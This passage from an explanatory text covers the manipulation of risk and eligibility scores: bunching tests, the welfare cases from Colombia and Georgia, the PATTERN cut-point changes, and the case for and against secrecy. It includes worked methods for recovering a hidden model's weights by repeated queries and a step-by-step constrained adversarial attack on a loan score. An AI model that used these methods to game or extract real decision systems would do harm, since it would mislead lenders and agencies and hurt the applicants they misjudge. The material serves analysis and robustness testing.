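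The evidence that politicians were involved is less direct. The break was larger in municipalities with close mayoral elections, where a few extra votes mattered more. It was smaller in those with more community organisations and more readers of the main national newspaper, although Camacho and Conover describe this evidence as only suggestive. Families want health insurance whether or not the election is close, so the link with elections is hard to explain if only families were cheating. But municipalities with close elections may differ from others in other ways, and families and politicians can both cheat at the same time. Camacho and Conover mention stories of families hiding their possessions and borrowing and lending children.

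### Testing for a jump

An excess of scores just on the favourable side of a threshold is called bunching. Economists usually test for it with a method that Justin McCrary published in 2008. The analyst first sorts the scores into narrow bins, making sure that no bin straddles the threshold, and counts the people in each. The next step is to fit one smooth curve to the counts on the favourable side and another to the counts on the unfavourable side, giving most weight to the bins nearest the threshold. The size of the jump is

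θ = ln(f₁) − ln(f₀)

Here f₁ is the height of the favourable curve where it reaches the threshold, and f₀ is the height of the other curve at the same point, both measured as the share of all people per point of score. If nobody can place a score precisely, the two heights should be about equal and θ should be near zero. Chance alone produces small jumps, so the analyst compares θ with its standard error, which is approximately

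√[ (24/5) × (1/f₁ + 1/f₀) / (n × h) ]

where n is the number of people and h is the width of the band of scores that each curve uses.

Suppose an agency has scored 10,000 families. At the threshold, the curve on the favourable side reaches 3 percent of families per point and the other reaches 2 percent, and each curve uses a band of 5 points. The jump, θ, is then ln 1.5, or 0.41, with a standard error of 0.09. Chance would almost never produce a jump this large, because it is more than four times its standard error.

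The test assumes that honest scores would form a smooth curve. Points tables often break this assumption because they have so few possible totals. Of the 192 possible records in the invented parole score, 25 have 7 points and only 22 have 8. If all the records were equally common, there would be a small excess on the low-risk side of the threshold even if everybody told the truth. A comparison with data that nobody had a reason to falsify, such as Colombia's household surveys, is then more convincing evidence of manipulation than the jump itself.

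A smooth curve doesn't prove honesty either. If false answers move fifty prisoners from 9 points to 7, and hostile ratings from officials move fifty others from 7 to 9, the number of prisoners at each score stays the same. The test also misses people who change more answers than they need to. Prisoner A, who has 9 points, can get to 7 by denying one item, but might deny two to be safe and end up at 5. Bunching appears mainly when somebody knows where the threshold is and changes no more than necessary, as a loan officer can by trying one figure after another.

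Even a large, real jump doesn't show who caused it. An excess of prisoners with 7 points would look the same whether the prisoners had lied, an interviewer had coached them or a clerk had edited the forms afterwards. The jump also doesn't prove that any answer is false. People who get only the errors that hurt them corrected will bunch, and so will people who work fewer hours to stay eligible for a benefit. To find out who changed the inputs and whether they are false, an investigator needs other records, such as the bank's log of trials.

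### Georgian households that ask for a second visit

Records from Georgia, the country in the Caucasus, provide more evidence about who changed the inputs. Its main welfare programme pays cash to poor households, and the payment falls in steps as a household's welfare score rises, with the largest drop at 65,000. McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024), in *Welfare Eligibility Manipulation*, compared each household's first score with its final one. The first scores were distributed smoothly across every step, but the final scores bunched just below 65,000, and a newer version of the density test confirmed the jump.

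Some households had a second assessment between the two scores. The welfare agency starts one when a household's situation changes, for example when a child is born or the family buys a car. A household can also request one, at least a year after the first, if it thinks its score is wrong. The share of households that made a request jumped from about 10 percent for first scores just below 65,000 to about 30 percent for those just above. Assessments started by the agency showed no such jump. This is good evidence that households initiated the changes near the threshold, because officials adjusting scores on their own would not have needed to wait for a request.

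Households that asked for a second assessment became much less likely to report rural assets, especially livestock, which they could move to a relative's farm before the inspector came. Their land and buildings didn't change. Some households may also have changed what they said about how much of the property they occupied.

McConnell and Millán-Quijano treat a request for reassessment as a sign of attempted manipulation, which is probably too broad. A household that deserves a score of 64,000 but gets 66,000 loses a lot of money, while one that deserves 62,000 but gets 64,000 loses much less, so honest requests should also jump at the 65,000 cutoff. Some of the missing cows may have been sold, since the researchers describe the strategy as "selling, or misreporting rural assets". A family that sells its only cow to qualify has reported the truth and may really be poorer. An unannounced visit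 a few months later would help distinguish families that sold their animals from those that hid them.

The households that responded to the threshold were poor. The study concentrates on families with total incomes of roughly $100 a month, and those who made requests because of the threshold tended to earn even less than the others. They were also more rural and 59 percent more likely to own a car or tractor, so they had more assets to hide. McConnell and Millán-Quijano estimate that manipulation added at least 25 percent to the programme's initial spending on this group. If many of the requests were honest, part of that money went to families who should have received it from the start.

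### Scores that people want to raise

Defendants and borrowers want to look low-risk, but applicants for help often benefit from looking worse off. The Colombian and Georgian scores give the poorest families the lowest numbers, so a family that exaggerates its poverty lowers its score. Surveys that rank homeless people for housing usually give the most vulnerable people the highest scores, so an applicant gains by scoring higher.

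The same person can face both incentives. Someone who denies using drugs at a parole hearing might report an addiction a few months later when applying for supported housing. Checks designed for one setting may be useless in the other. The Lie Scale in COMPAS flags answers that are too good to be true, so it wouldn't catch a person who invents an illness.

Some applicants who would gain from a higher score don't try to get one. An applicant who is ashamed of an addiction or afraid of losing custody of a child may hide a real problem from a stranger. A caseworker who knows the scoring can persuade that applicant to mention the addiction, and can just as easily persuade another applicant to invent one. Both raise the score, but only inventing an addiction is manipulation, because mentioning a real one makes the score more accurate.

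Replacing the applicant's answers with hospital, shelter and jail records would remove most of the opportunity for coaching. It would also change who gets help, because a person who has been ill for years without seeing a doctor would have no record of the illness. The agency would need to check whether records or answers better identify the people who come to harm without housing.

### When the agency moves the threshold

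An agency can change thousands of decisions without changing anyone's inputs. This isn't manipulation as defined here, but the result is similar because people get a different decision while their actual risk stays the same.

PATTERN, the federal prison risk score, gives each person a general rating and a violence rating, and the worse of the two counts. The Department of Justice published the first cut points, the scores that separate one category from the next, in July 2019. Under them, a man with 21 points or fewer was classed as minimum risk for violence.

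In March and April 2020, Attorney General William Barr told federal prisons to prioritize minimal-risk prisoners for home confinement so that fewer of them would catch COVID-19. That May, ProPublica's *Bill Barr Promised to Release Prisoners Threatened by Coronavirus* revealed that the Bureau of Prisons had meanwhile drafted a policy, without telling the public, that lowered the minimal-risk limit for men from 21 points to 6.

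Blayne Davis, a 38-year-old serving time for fraud in Louisiana, had a violence score of 7. He had completed more than 30 classes and expected to go home. When officials didn't call his name, he showed staff the published chart from 2019. They eventually gave him a different chart, which had typing errors and no letterhead and put him one point over the limit. Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, told ProPublica that changing the cut points effectively changes the instrument.

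The Bureau replied that the 2019 report was interim and that the department had posted an update in January 2020. ProPublica found nothing in that update about stricter categories. However, the score had also changed. The Department of Justice's *First Step Act Annual Report* (2022) explains that the 2020 version left out some inputs, including age at first arrest, because of concerns about racial disparities. If the missing inputs used to add points, typical scores would have fallen, and the Bureau would have needed a lower limit just to keep the same people in the category. To judge how much stricter the new limit was, one would need to know what share of prisoners each version rated as minimum risk.

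The changes are hard to follow in the published documents. The Bureau of Prisons' *FSA Training Plan* contains the original limits for men. The bureau's undated sheet, *Cut points used when calculating an inmates Risk of Recidivism*, has the same limit of 6 that Davis faced. The bureau's *Cut Points Used for PATTERN v. 1.3* contains the limits in force since 2022.

| Category for men | Original | Undated sheet | Since May 2022 |
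|---|---|---|---|
| General score, minimum risk | 10 or less | 10 or less | 5 or less |
| General score, low risk | 11 to 33 | 11 to 30 | 6 to 39 |
| Violence score, minimum risk | 21 or less | 6 or less | 7 or less |
| Violence score, low risk | 22 to 35 | 7 to 24 | 8 to 24 |

The 2022 change made the general score more lenient overall, and the Attorney General announced it publicly with reasons. Its aims included letting more people earn and use credits towards early release and reducing racial disparities, while still protecting the public. Using data on people released in 2016 and 2017, the department estimated that the share of men rated minimum or low on the general score would rise from 44.0 to 55.2 percent, so about one man in nine would move into those categories without doing anything. The share would rise from 55.7 to 65.2 percent for white men and from 31.7 to 43.1 percent for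 Black men.

The department also published outcomes for the people in each new category. Within three years of release, 32.7 percent of the men in the low category had a new arrest or returned to federal prison, compared with 62.9 percent in the medium category. Readers can use these figures to decide whether they agree with the new cutoff, which Davis couldn't do with the chart he received.

The same report describes the cut points for violence as unchanged, but they don't match the undated sheet. In the report, the minimum category for men ends at 7 instead of 6, and the low category for women ends at 11 instead of 19. Either the Bureau revised the limits between the two documents, or the sheet shows limits that were no longer in use.

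A density test would not detect a moved threshold. Changing the threshold from 30 to 39 leaves every score the same, so it causes no bunching at either number. The only trace is in the documents, and an outsider needs every version of the cut points, with dates, to reconstruct which category each person would have been in at a given time.

### Who can still change a PATTERN score

PATTERN is still in use. The Bureau of Prisons' policy *First Step Act Assessments, Programming, and Incentives* (7 May 2026) describes it as an automated score that ordinarily changes because a prisoner gets older, completes a programme or receives an incident report. Staff used to calculate scores by hand, and in 2020 outside consultants found errors in the scoring rules themselves. According to GAO's *Federal Prisons*, staff now press a button and the software takes the inputs from the prison database.

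Automation stops staff from trying one figure after another on the scoring form, as the loan officers did, but it doesn't check what staff have already put in the database. An officer still writes each incident report, and staff still record who has completed which programme. Ten programmes and one other activity can lower a prisoner's score. GAO found inaccurate records of programme participation, which prison officials blamed on data entry errors. In September 2026, officials told GAO that they had replaced the old database and that authorised staff could now see everyone's risk assessments and programme records in the new one. This should make errors easier for staff to notice.

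The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) examines whether falling scores go with falling risk, using data on 40,293 people released between October 2018 and September 2019. On the general score, the share of men in the minimum or low category rose from about 42 percent at their first assessment to 52 percent at their last, and ageing explained only part of the improvement. People who had moved to a lower category generally had the lowest recidivism rates.

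This is encouraging, but all of these people left prison before PATTERN came into use in January 2020, and the researchers calculated their scores afterwards from old records. Nobody in the study could have taken a class to improve a PATTERN score, or asked an officer to overlook an incident because of one. Data on people released later are needed to test whether lower scores still go with lower risk when the points can shorten a prison stay by months. As of January 2026, the latest PATTERN review on the Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA* page was from August 2024, although the law calls for a new one every year.

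### Choosing a different model

A developer can also leave the inputs and the threshold alone and change the model. Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, trained their own models on COMPAS records from Broward County. By editing a model's internal numbers, they could reverse the decision about any one defendant in their validation data while keeping the model's error score within 1 percent of the best model's. Without such edits, a developer who trained many ordinary models and picked the most convenient one could have reversed the decision for 38.4 percent of 563 defendants at the same tolerance. That share fell to 22.9 percent if the model also had to pass further checks on accuracy and fairness.

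## Whether keeping the model secret prevents manipulation

Colombia's poverty scores began to bunch just below the threshold after municipal officials learned the formula. An obvious remedy is to keep the formula secret. The argument for doing so goes as follows:

1. People who know how a score works will exploit it.
2. Exploiting a score makes it less accurate.
3. Secrecy keeps people from learning how the score works.
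4. Secrecy does less harm than the manipulation it prevents.
5. So agencies should keep their scoring models secret.

Governments and companies often argue that keeping a model secret prevents manipulation. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) collects examples. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, uses a secret score called DIF to help choose which returns to audit, and doesn't tell taxpayers even their own scores. In a 2012 case in California, a judge accepted that people who knew their scores might work out how to lower them and avoid an audit. American freedom-of-information law exempts law enforcement techniques and guidelines that could help people get around the law. When a consumer group asked four large insurers for their scoring models, the insurers successfully argued that the models were trade secrets and that confidentiality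 was in the public interest.

### Would people exploit a rule they knew?

Tax audits provide the best argument that secrecy prevents manipulation, because taxpayers fill in their own returns and a false claim is caught only if somebody checks it. Suppose the IRS audited people only when they claimed more than 10 percent of their income in charitable gifts. Anyone who knew this could invent gifts worth 9 percent without being audited.

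Cofone and Strandburg reply that few rules are this easy to exploit. For a rule to be exploited, its inputs must be only loosely connected to what the decision maker cares about, people must be able to change them, and the changes must lead to wrong decisions. The Public Safety Assessment, the bail score, doesn't meet the second condition. Its factors are public, but a defendant who knows them still can't change a past conviction or a missed court date.

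Their argument is weaker for questionnaires. They say people can rarely falsify the data directly and so usually have to change the behaviour behind it. That is true of a score based on court or bank records, but on the invented parole form, a prisoner who wants to appear employed can simply claim to have a job.

### Does exploitation make the score less accurate?

Bambauer and Zarsky (2018), in *The Algorithm Game*, think that it often does, and that in extreme cases it could make decisions arbitrary. They also count gaming as a gain in autonomy, because it gives people some control over how others judge them. They deliberately don't rank autonomy against accuracy, and make only modest policy recommendations.

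How much accuracy suffers depends partly on whether everyone changes their behavior by the same amount. If a lender's score counts phone calls and every applicant makes ten extra calls a week, the ranking of applicants stays the same, and the lender can subtract ten. If only half of them do it, the lender can't tell an applicant who naturally makes 30 calls from one who naturally makes 20 and added ten. With yes-or-no questions, accuracy can suffer even when everyone responds the same way. If every prisoner denies using drugs, the lack of variation makes the question useless for telling prisoners apart.

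Uneven manipulation can occasionally make a score more accurate. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) shows in a simulation that this can happen if the people who manipulate the score most easily are also the ones the decision maker is looking for. For example, an employer looking for people who are good with computers might learn something from who manages to game an online application. It's hard to think of a similar benefit in parole, where being good at lying on forms is not a sign of low risk.

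Bambauer and Zarsky add that some groups are less willing or less able than others to game a score. This complicates the case for secrecy, because a secret that leaks to a few people gives them an advantage over everyone else. Full disclosure would give everyone the same information, though some people would still be better able to use it.

### Guessing the rule

Secrecy is most likely to prevent manipulation when people get few attempts and can't easily guess how the inputs affect the score. Prisoners get few attempts, since they may wait months or years between assessments and see only one result each time.

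But the effects of many questions are easy to guess. In the invented parole score, every unfavourable answer adds points, so a prisoner who can get to low risk at all can do it without knowing the weights, by giving the favourable answer to every question.

Secrecy here increases the number of lies. One denial would be enough if prisoner A knew the points table, but without it A has to deny both the unemployment and the friends to be safe. If each lie has a 10 percent chance of discovery, independently of the other, A's risk of being caught rises from 10 to 19 percent. Some prisoners would then decide that lying isn't worth it. The rest would put more false answers on the form than if the table were public.

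### Learning the rule by trying inputs

Someone who can try different inputs doesn't have to guess. Suppose that a clerk has access to the program that calculates the invented parole score but can't see the points table. The clerk enters a prisoner aged 25 or over with no arrests and nothing unfavourable, and gets 0. Changing only the age to under 25 gives 3, so that line is worth 3 points. Changing only the employment answer gives 2, and so on. Seven tries, one for the starting record and one for each input, reveal all six weights. (A few more would reveal that arrests stop counting after five.)

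The clerk can recover the weights even if the program shows only "high risk" or "low risk". Each arrest adds one point, so the clerk raises the number of arrests until the category changes, then does the same with one answer altered. The difference between the two arrest counts equals the number of points that the altered answer added or removed.

| Rest of the record | Arrests needed for high risk |
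|---|---|
| Under 25, nothing else | 5 |
| Under 25, unemployed | 3 |
| 25 or over, unemployed, friends with arrest records | 4 |
| Under 25, unemployed, friends with arrest records | 1 |

Unemployment reduces the number of arrests needed from 5 to 3, so it is worth two arrests. Being under 25 reduces it from 4 to 1, so it is worth three. Repeating the employment test shows that friends, drug use and disciplinary problems are also worth two arrests each. The clerk needs to find seven such thresholds. Each takes at most three tries if the clerk starts in the middle of the range, so 21 tries are enough to reconstruct a table that covers 192 possible records.

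In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek studied an attacker who can submit records to a classifier and see only its decisions. Their main insight was that the attacker doesn't need to learn the whole rule, only to find an easy way across the boundary. For a weighted sum of yes-or-no inputs that are all equally hard to change, they proved that an attacker can cross the boundary with at most twice the minimum number of changes, and that the number of tries needed stays manageable as the number of inputs grows.

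Florian Tramèr and colleagues applied the idea to commercial prediction services in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). Many of these services returned a probability along with each decision. For a logistic model with probability p,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

so every answer gives one linear equation in the unknown weights w and constant b. A model with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to solve for them exactly. Hiding the probabilities made the attack slower but didn't prevent it.

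Newer auditing tools have made this kind of search easier. An outsider can use the 2025 test by Cheon and colleagues to look for a crossing if they can query the model as freely as an auditor.

### Who gets to try

How well secrecy prevents manipulation depends largely on how many attempts people get. The bank's loan officers could change a customer's figures and request a new rating within minutes, so they didn't need to see the formula. Glenn Rodríguez couldn't test changes this way and had to compare his form with those of other prisoners.

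Borrowers can sometimes create extra attempts. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, cite a Bloomberg report about an African lender that scored applicants by how they used their phones. A fraudster spent several months using 30 SIM cards to generate data and studying which loans the company approved, and worked out enough of the formula to take $30,000 in one day.

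Explanations can reveal the boundary too. A lender that tells a refused applicant "you would have been approved with one fewer loan" has described a record that would be approved. If the lender uses a weighted sum, lets every input change freely and reports the closest approved record in straight-line distance, the suggested changes are proportional to the weights. For example, if the suggested changes are 4 more units of income and 2 more of savings, income has twice the weight of savings. An explanation that changes only one input reveals less about the formula, but it may be enough for the applicant to get approved.

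The decision maker can limit the number of attempts, hide the numerical score or keep changing the model. Lenders commonly combine secrecy with retraining, or refitting the model to recent data. But the new model may be just as easy to exploit. In a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, people learned to exploit one input, so retraining shifted weight to the others. People then exploited those, and the next retraining shifted weight back to the first. Each version fitted its training data well but failed once people responded to it. The researchers chose the simulation's numbers to show how bad this could get, and in some other settings repeated retraining does reach a stable model.

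### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues also measured the value of secrecy when people have money at stake. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use, such as how many calls they made and when they sent texts. The app imitated those of Kenyan lenders that use phone records to decide who gets a loan. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so they paid participants for appearing to be a particular type of person.

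In some weeks, participants earned the same whatever they did, which showed their normal behaviour. In others, the app paid them for changing one behaviour, for example 12 shillings for every incoming call. (A shilling was worth about one US cent.) The researchers used the responses to estimate how costly each behaviour was to change. They assumed that changing a behaviour by a actions a week costs

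½ca²

cents, where c is larger for behaviours that are harder to change. Someone who earns β cents per action gains βa − ½ca² in total, which is highest when a = β/c. The table shows some of the estimates of c and the change that each implies for a typical participant who earns one cent per action.

| Behaviour | c | Change per week for 1 cent per action |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
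| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who text the participant | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Texts are cheap and easy to send, and a friend will usually reply, so a score that counts texts is easy to manipulate. Getting more people to send texts is much harder. Participants also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour, with those at the 90th percentile finding it about twice as easy as those at the 10th.

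In the last stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if their phone use made them look like, for example, high earners or intelligent people. Some participants saw only the target and the reward. Others also saw the formula and could use sliders to calculate what different behaviour would earn. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, updated August 2026) gives an example in which the app paid 200 shillings, minus 1 for every ten texts sent, minus 1 for every ten texts sent or received in the evening, plus 5 for every ten calls made.

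The researchers compared two kinds of formula. The standard kind assumed people would keep using their phones as before. The "strategy-robust" kind used the estimated costs to predict how people would respond, and generally gave less weight to behaviour that was easy to change. The table shows the typical difference, in dollars, between what the formula paid people and what it should have paid them given their real characteristics.

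| Formula | Secret | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard formula increased its error by 23 percent. Replacing the secret standard formula with a disclosed strategy-robust one increased the error by only 9.3 percent (about 8 percent in the 2020 version of the study). The 9.3 percent figure slightly understates the effect of disclosure, because the strategy-robust formula was a little more accurate than the standard one when both were secret. Disclosing the strategy-robust formula increased its own error by 11 percent. The estimates are fairly imprecise, with 95 percent confidence intervals of roughly 11 to 35 percent for the 23 percent increase and 1 to 18 percent for the 9.3 percent increase.

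These results are the best evidence that secrecy can work. The secret standard formula had an error of $3.78, barely more than the $3.66 in weeks when participants' behaviour didn't affect their pay. People tried to respond but guessed badly. When the formula was secret, only 38.5 percent of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction it rewarded, compared with 75.4 percent when people could see it. For example, the formula for income was hard to guess because high earners made more calls but sent fewer texts.

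A parole questionnaire lacks this protection because its scoring is easier to guess. Participants in the experiment also had little chance to learn by trial and error, because they found out their earnings only once a week. A lender that keeps the same formula for years gives borrowers much more time to work it out. The stakes in the experiment were also lower, since participants could earn at most about $10 a week, while a low-risk rating might give a prisoner an extra year of freedom. The percentages therefore don't measure how much accuracy a parole score would lose if its formula were disclosed.

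The study does show that the loss from disclosure depends on which inputs a formula uses and how heavily it weights them. When a decision maker says that disclosure would ruin a score, the problem may be that the score relies too much on inputs that are easy to change.

### State v. Loomis and the costs of secrecy

The harm from secrecy depends on what happens after the score. A taxpayer selected for an IRS audit loses relatively little by not knowing why, because the auditor can check the real accounts and find nothing wrong. A score that influences a prison sentence has no such check afterwards, so a defendant has a much stronger reason to see how the score works.

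The best-known case on this question is *State v. Loomis*. In February 2013, Wisconsin police found Eric Loomis driving a car that had been involved in a shooting. He pleaded guilty to eluding an officer. COMPAS rated him high risk, and the judge considered the score along with his criminal record and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, arguing that using a secret formula violated his right to due process, or fair legal procedure, because he couldn't challenge its accuracy or scientific validity.

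Loomis argued that defendants have a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that to use this right they must be able to check the information. In his view, nobody can check a score without knowing how the answers turn into a number. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the challenge in 2016. It stressed that judges were free to disregard the score, and noted that Loomis could check whether the answers and criminal history in his report were correct. In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

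The court did require Wisconsin pre-sentence reports that include a COMPAS score to carry a warning that, among other things, the company has used its ownership of the formula to avoid disclosing how it weighs the factors. But the warning doesn't explain how to correct for the problem. The law professor Brandon Garrett, whom Rudin and colleagues quote, points out that judges may freely discount the score but understand its calculation no better than the defence does.

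Rudin and colleagues argue that secrecy makes decisions worse. If a defendant has joined a new drug treatment programme that the score doesn't include, the judge needs to know how much other factors count in the score to adjust for it. Without knowing this, the judge can follow or ignore the score but can't sensibly combine it with other information. A judge might also be lenient because a defendant is young, without knowing how many points the score added for being young.

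Keeping the model secret might prevent some false answers, but it also makes it harder for judges to use the score well and for anyone to notice mistakes. Rudin and colleagues mention that Broward County has used the COMPAS score meant for parole to make pretrial release decisions. They also see no clear evidence that COMPAS predicts better than simple public models. If it doesn't, a court loses no accuracy by switching to a public model, unless that model is easier to manipulate.

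In *Loomis*, the company kept its model secret to protect a trade secret, not to prevent gaming. A company can have a legitimate interest in stopping competitors from copying its product, but that interest has no bearing on whether defendants would lie if they knew the weights. A patent might also protect that interest while making the model public. In 2020 Rudin and colleagues noted that the company was trying to publish its model this way.

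### Three kinds of disclosure

An agency can disclose some information about its model and keep the rest secret. It can disclose which inputs count, how much each one counts, or how it calculated one person's score. Each of these is useful for different purposes.

| Disclosure | What an honest prisoner can do with it | What a dishonest prisoner can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs count | Check those entries, and object to unfair ones | Avoid lying about questions that don't matter |
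| Weights and threshold | Recalculate the score, and see which errors matter | Tell as few lies as possible |
| The prisoner's own calculation | Find a wrong entry or a mistake in the addition | Plan for the next assessment |

Loomis could see mostly his own inputs. He could have spotted a wrong arrest count but not a mistake in how the software used it. Rodríguez knew that an answer was wrong, but not how much it mattered. He could have learned that directly by seeing how his score was calculated.

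Individual calculations reveal the weights. In the invented score, prisoner A's sheet would list 3 points for age, 2 for two arrests, 2 for unemployment and 2 for friends. Prisoner D's sheet would add the points for drug use and disciplinary problems. Together the two sheets would contain everything in the table except the cap on arrests and the threshold. So an agency that gives people their own calculations should assume the weights will become public.

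An agency does little harm by publishing the weights for inputs from official records, such as age and past arrests, because this gives prisoners no new way to change their scores. If the model also uses unverified answers, knowing their weights helps a dishonest prisoner choose which lies to tell. The agency could reduce this risk by checking the answers, which would also catch prisoners who had guessed which lies would help.

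Yoo (2024), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI*, argues that transparency proposals focus too much on inputs and weights and should also cover training data. For a risk score, this would include where and when the developers collected their cases. A defence lawyer could use that information to argue that a score built on one state's prisoners doesn't suit another's, but it would do little to help someone plan a false answer.

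Secrecy is easier to justify for some parts of a system than for the weights. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of Reddit, a discussion site that published most of its code but withheld a small part designed to hinder fake voting. Similarly, a prison could publish its points table without saying which answers it will check this month. Prisoners would then have to treat every lie as risky, and honest prisoners would lose nothing.

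Bambauer and Zarsky observe that American credit, employment and insurance laws often require decision makers to be open about their methods, even though this makes gaming easier. Tax law and the law of criminal investigation are more concerned with making people disclose the truth. Cofone and Strandburg want the debate to focus on what to disclose rather than whether to disclose. They warn against leaving the choice entirely to decision makers, who may prefer secrecy because it is cheaper than building a score that is harder to game, and because the people they misjudge suffer much of the harm.

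### Secret from whom?

Officials can manipulate a risk score by changing its inputs, and they often know more about the formula than the person being scored. Most arguments for secrecy assume instead that the person being scored is the one who would cheat. Replying to critics, the company behind COMPAS wrote that every agency using its tools already has full access to the risk variables, logic and scoring processes. Defendants don't have that access, so an official may know how to raise a score without the defendant being able to notice.

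In Colombia, too, officials had the formula and families did not. Sharing it with families might have tempted more of them to lie, but it would also have let a family that missed out on health insurance see that a neighbour with a bigger house had got a lower score for no clear reason.

Keeping the formula secret from officials would help only if they couldn't guess it. The evaluator who filled in Rodríguez's form didn't need to know any weights to see that ticking "yes" for "notable disciplinary issues" would count against him.

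## Testing a scoring model against chosen inputs

Researchers measure a model's adversarial robustness by deliberately altering inputs and counting how many decisions change. They call the program that alters the inputs an attack, even when a lender or agency runs it on its own model. Researchers developed most of the well-known attacks for image classifiers, and these attacks can give meaningless results on a table of personal data.

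### Why image methods mislead

Every input to an image classifier is a pixel on the same scale, and any pixel can take any value. The tester limits how much each pixel may change, keeping the limit small enough that a person would see no difference in the picture. The tester then searches within that limit for a change that makes the classifier give a wrong answer.

The inputs in a personal record have different units, and some are fixed while others must agree with each other. In *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) applied attacks designed for images to models that classify people in the COMPAS records as "medium-low" or "high" risk. One attack took the record of an 80-year-old man with no prior offences and changed his age to 18 and his prior offences to 38. The model changed its prediction to "high". The altered record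 still placed him in the age group "greater than 45", and the attack had also changed his race from Caucasian to Native American.

A change of 0.1 to an input can be small or large, depending on the scale the tester chooses. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, used 396,030 loans from the American company Lending Club, in which yearly incomes run from 0 to about $8.7 million. For these incomes, a change of 0.1 is about $870,000 if the tester rescales income to run from 0 to 1, but about $6,200 if the tester divides income by its standard deviation. Niewzwaag and colleagues used the 0-to-1 scale with a limit of 0.1, but their limit in dollars may have been lower because they first removed some implausible values.

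*Not All Datasets Are Born Equal* (2020) gives a definition of a valid altered record x*:

P(X = x* | y) > δ, and x*ᵢ = xᵢ for every fixed input i

The first part requires such a record to have a likelihood of at least δ among real people with outcome y. The second requires fixed inputs to stay unchanged.

A valid record can look very different from the original. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) argues that the main limit on a change should be its cost to the person making it. An applicant who earns $30,000 and claims $50,000 has made a large change, but a lender who never saw the true figure has no reason to notice.

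### One constrained test, step by step

Suppose a lender adds 1 point of risk for each $1,000 borrowed, 1 for each $10 of monthly instalment and 10 for each past default, then subtracts 1 for each $1,000 of yearly income. It refuses anyone with 20 points or more. An applicant with an income of $30,000 and one past default asks for $10,000 over 36 months at 1 percent a month. The instalment follows from the other terms of the loan:

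instalment = L × r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1)

Here L is the loan, r the monthly interest rate and t the number of months. The result is $332.14, so the applicant has 10 + 33.2 + 10 − 30 = 23.2 points, which is 3.2 too many.

DeepFool, an attack that seeks the boundary, takes the shortest route across. With no restrictions, that route consists mainly of having 0.31 fewer past defaults. A constrained version works like this:

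1. Freeze the fixed inputs. The past default comes from a credit bureau, so only the loan, the instalment and the income can change.
2. Move the other inputs to the boundary. Each closes a third of the gap. The loan falls to $8,929, the stated income rises to $31,071 and the instalment falls to $321.43.
3. Apply the limit. If the tester allows income to rise by at most $2,000, this change is small enough.
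4. Repair contradictions. The instalment on a loan of $8,929 is $296.56, so the program overwrites the $321.43.
5. Score the repaired record. It has 17.5 points, and the lender would approve it. If it still had 20 or more, the program would go back to step 2.
6. Check all the rules again, and count a success only if the record is valid and the decision has changed.

If the tester skipped step 4, the final check would reject the record because the instalment doesn't match the loan, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the applicant couldn't cross the decision boundary.

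This kind of attack works less well on yes-or-no answers because it produces fractions. For prisoner A in the invented parole score, it would reduce "unemployed" and "has friends with arrest records" from 1 to about 0.63 each. Rounding turns both back into 1, so it seems that A can't change the result, although denying either one would be enough to do so. For short questionnaires, it's better to try every permitted combination of answers, as with the reachable sets above.

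### Success rate, robust accuracy and cost to flip

Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 applicants, and an attack reverses 60 of those 80 decisions. The **attack success rate** is the share of attacked records whose decision the attack reverses, here 60 / 80, or 75 percent. **Robust accuracy** is the share of all tested records that the model still gets right under attack, here 20 percent. The **cost to flip** applies to one person, and is the cost of the cheapest permitted change that reverses the decision:

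cost to flip = min c(x, x′), over all x′ in R(x) with f(x′) ≠ f(x)

The refused applicant could cross the decision boundary by overstating income by a little over $3,214. They could also cross it honestly by asking for about $744 less.

Success rates from different studies are often not comparable. He and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever the model's answer afterward differs from the true label, even if the model was already wrong. By this measure, an attack that reversed every decision would have a success rate equal to the model's ordinary accuracy, because reversing a wrong decision makes it correct. On the COMPAS records, the models' ordinary accuracy was 80 to 81 percent, and most of the attacks had success rates of 79 to 81 percent. These attacks therefore probably reversed nearly all the decisions, rather than about four-fifths of them.

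Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) use a stricter test in *TabularBench*. They attack only correct decisions that somebody would want to reverse, such as refusals of bad loans. They count an attack as a failure if it produces an invalid record.

Success rates and robust accuracy also give every reversed decision the same weight, so a fraudulent loan of $1,000 counts as much as one of $40,000. A lender could compare what it would cost each person to reverse a decision with what that person would gain, but most benchmarks don't report this comparison.

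### How much the rules matter

TabularBench was the first large benchmark of this kind for neural networks on tabular data, with more than 200 models and five datasets. The table shows percent accuracy on one of those datasets, which has 1.2 million Lending Club loans. Adversarial training adds altered records, labeled with the correct answers, to the training data.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy after adversarial training |
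|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 7.9 | 70.3 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 0.0 | 63.0 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 2.4 | 10.4 |
| STG | 66.4 | 53.6 | 12.1 |

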